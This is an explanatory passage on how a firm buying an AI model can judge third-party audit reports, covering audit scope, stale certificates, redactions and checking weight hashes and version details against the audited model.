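An audit can be correct and still mislead a buyer who thinks it covered more than it did. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might examine a seller's best-known model when the buyer is purchasing a smaller one trained on different data. Or the auditor might find the pretraining filter excellent but never learn that the seller fine-tuned the model on unfiltered biology papers. Desai makes the same complaint about favourable reports with a narrow scope.

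Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company and be free to widen their scope when they find something odd. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company. This makes sense for judging a large developer's overall risk. For the firm's purchase, a narrow audit could be enough, and much cheaper, as long as it covers every dataset used to train the model.

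Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. The claim that a model is "free of dangerous virology" is just as vague. An auditor could more easily check a specific statement about a filter, such as the firm might ask for in a warranty.

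Reports also go out of date, because developers can change a model's hidden instructions, filters or weights within days, and findings about its behaviour may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should list the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them changes. Slow-moving matters such as management would be reviewed every six or twelve months, each new release would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the service continuously. They admit that there is no agreement on how big a change must be to count. Desai mentions a commercial certificate for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting, which is better than a single test but could still leave a buyer relying on a result almost three months old.

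An auditor's findings about what went into a pretraining run remain true even if the seller puts a new filter on the server. Further training can make them incomplete, however, so the firm would need evidence about everything the seller added later.

Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer because some of it is justified, such as keeping lists of hazardous papers private. METR keeps the right to disclose that a company redacted something and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know when something important is missing.

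Cotra favors publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too. If an auditor publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it did a good job, and companies can get away with hiring a friendly one. An auditor checking for hazardous knowledge could at least publish its method, its sample size and the error rate it found.

### Matching a report to the model received

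Before relying on an audit report, the firm has to check more than the product name to confirm that the report covers the model it received. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but a buyer choosing among today's leading open-weight models may be considering GLM 5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Versions can differ even before release. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused 2.1 percent of certain requests, but OpenAI launched a different version.

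The best way for a firm to check that downloaded weights are the ones audited is to compare their hashes with those in the auditor's report. A compressed copy won't match, so the report doesn't directly cover it. If the report contains no hashes, the firm can ask the auditor, preferably directly, to confirm the hashes of its files.

A customer of a paid interface has no files to hash, but can compare the version name, test dates and safeguard settings in the audit report with those of the service it is buying, and ask the seller to guarantee in the contract that they match. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, gives its assessment window, February 16 to March 16, at the top. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors are also supposed to verify that the system they tested is the one customers use. An attested audit, run inside protected hardware, could extend that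 check to individual answers.

If the seller fine-tuned somebody else's model, the firm may need two reports, one on the base model and one on the seller's additions. The seller should be able to give the hash of the base model, so that the firm can compare it with the hash in the base model's report. Once the firm fine-tunes the model on its own protocols, both reports describe only the model as purchased, and the firm has to repeat whatever tests it can on the fine-tuned version.
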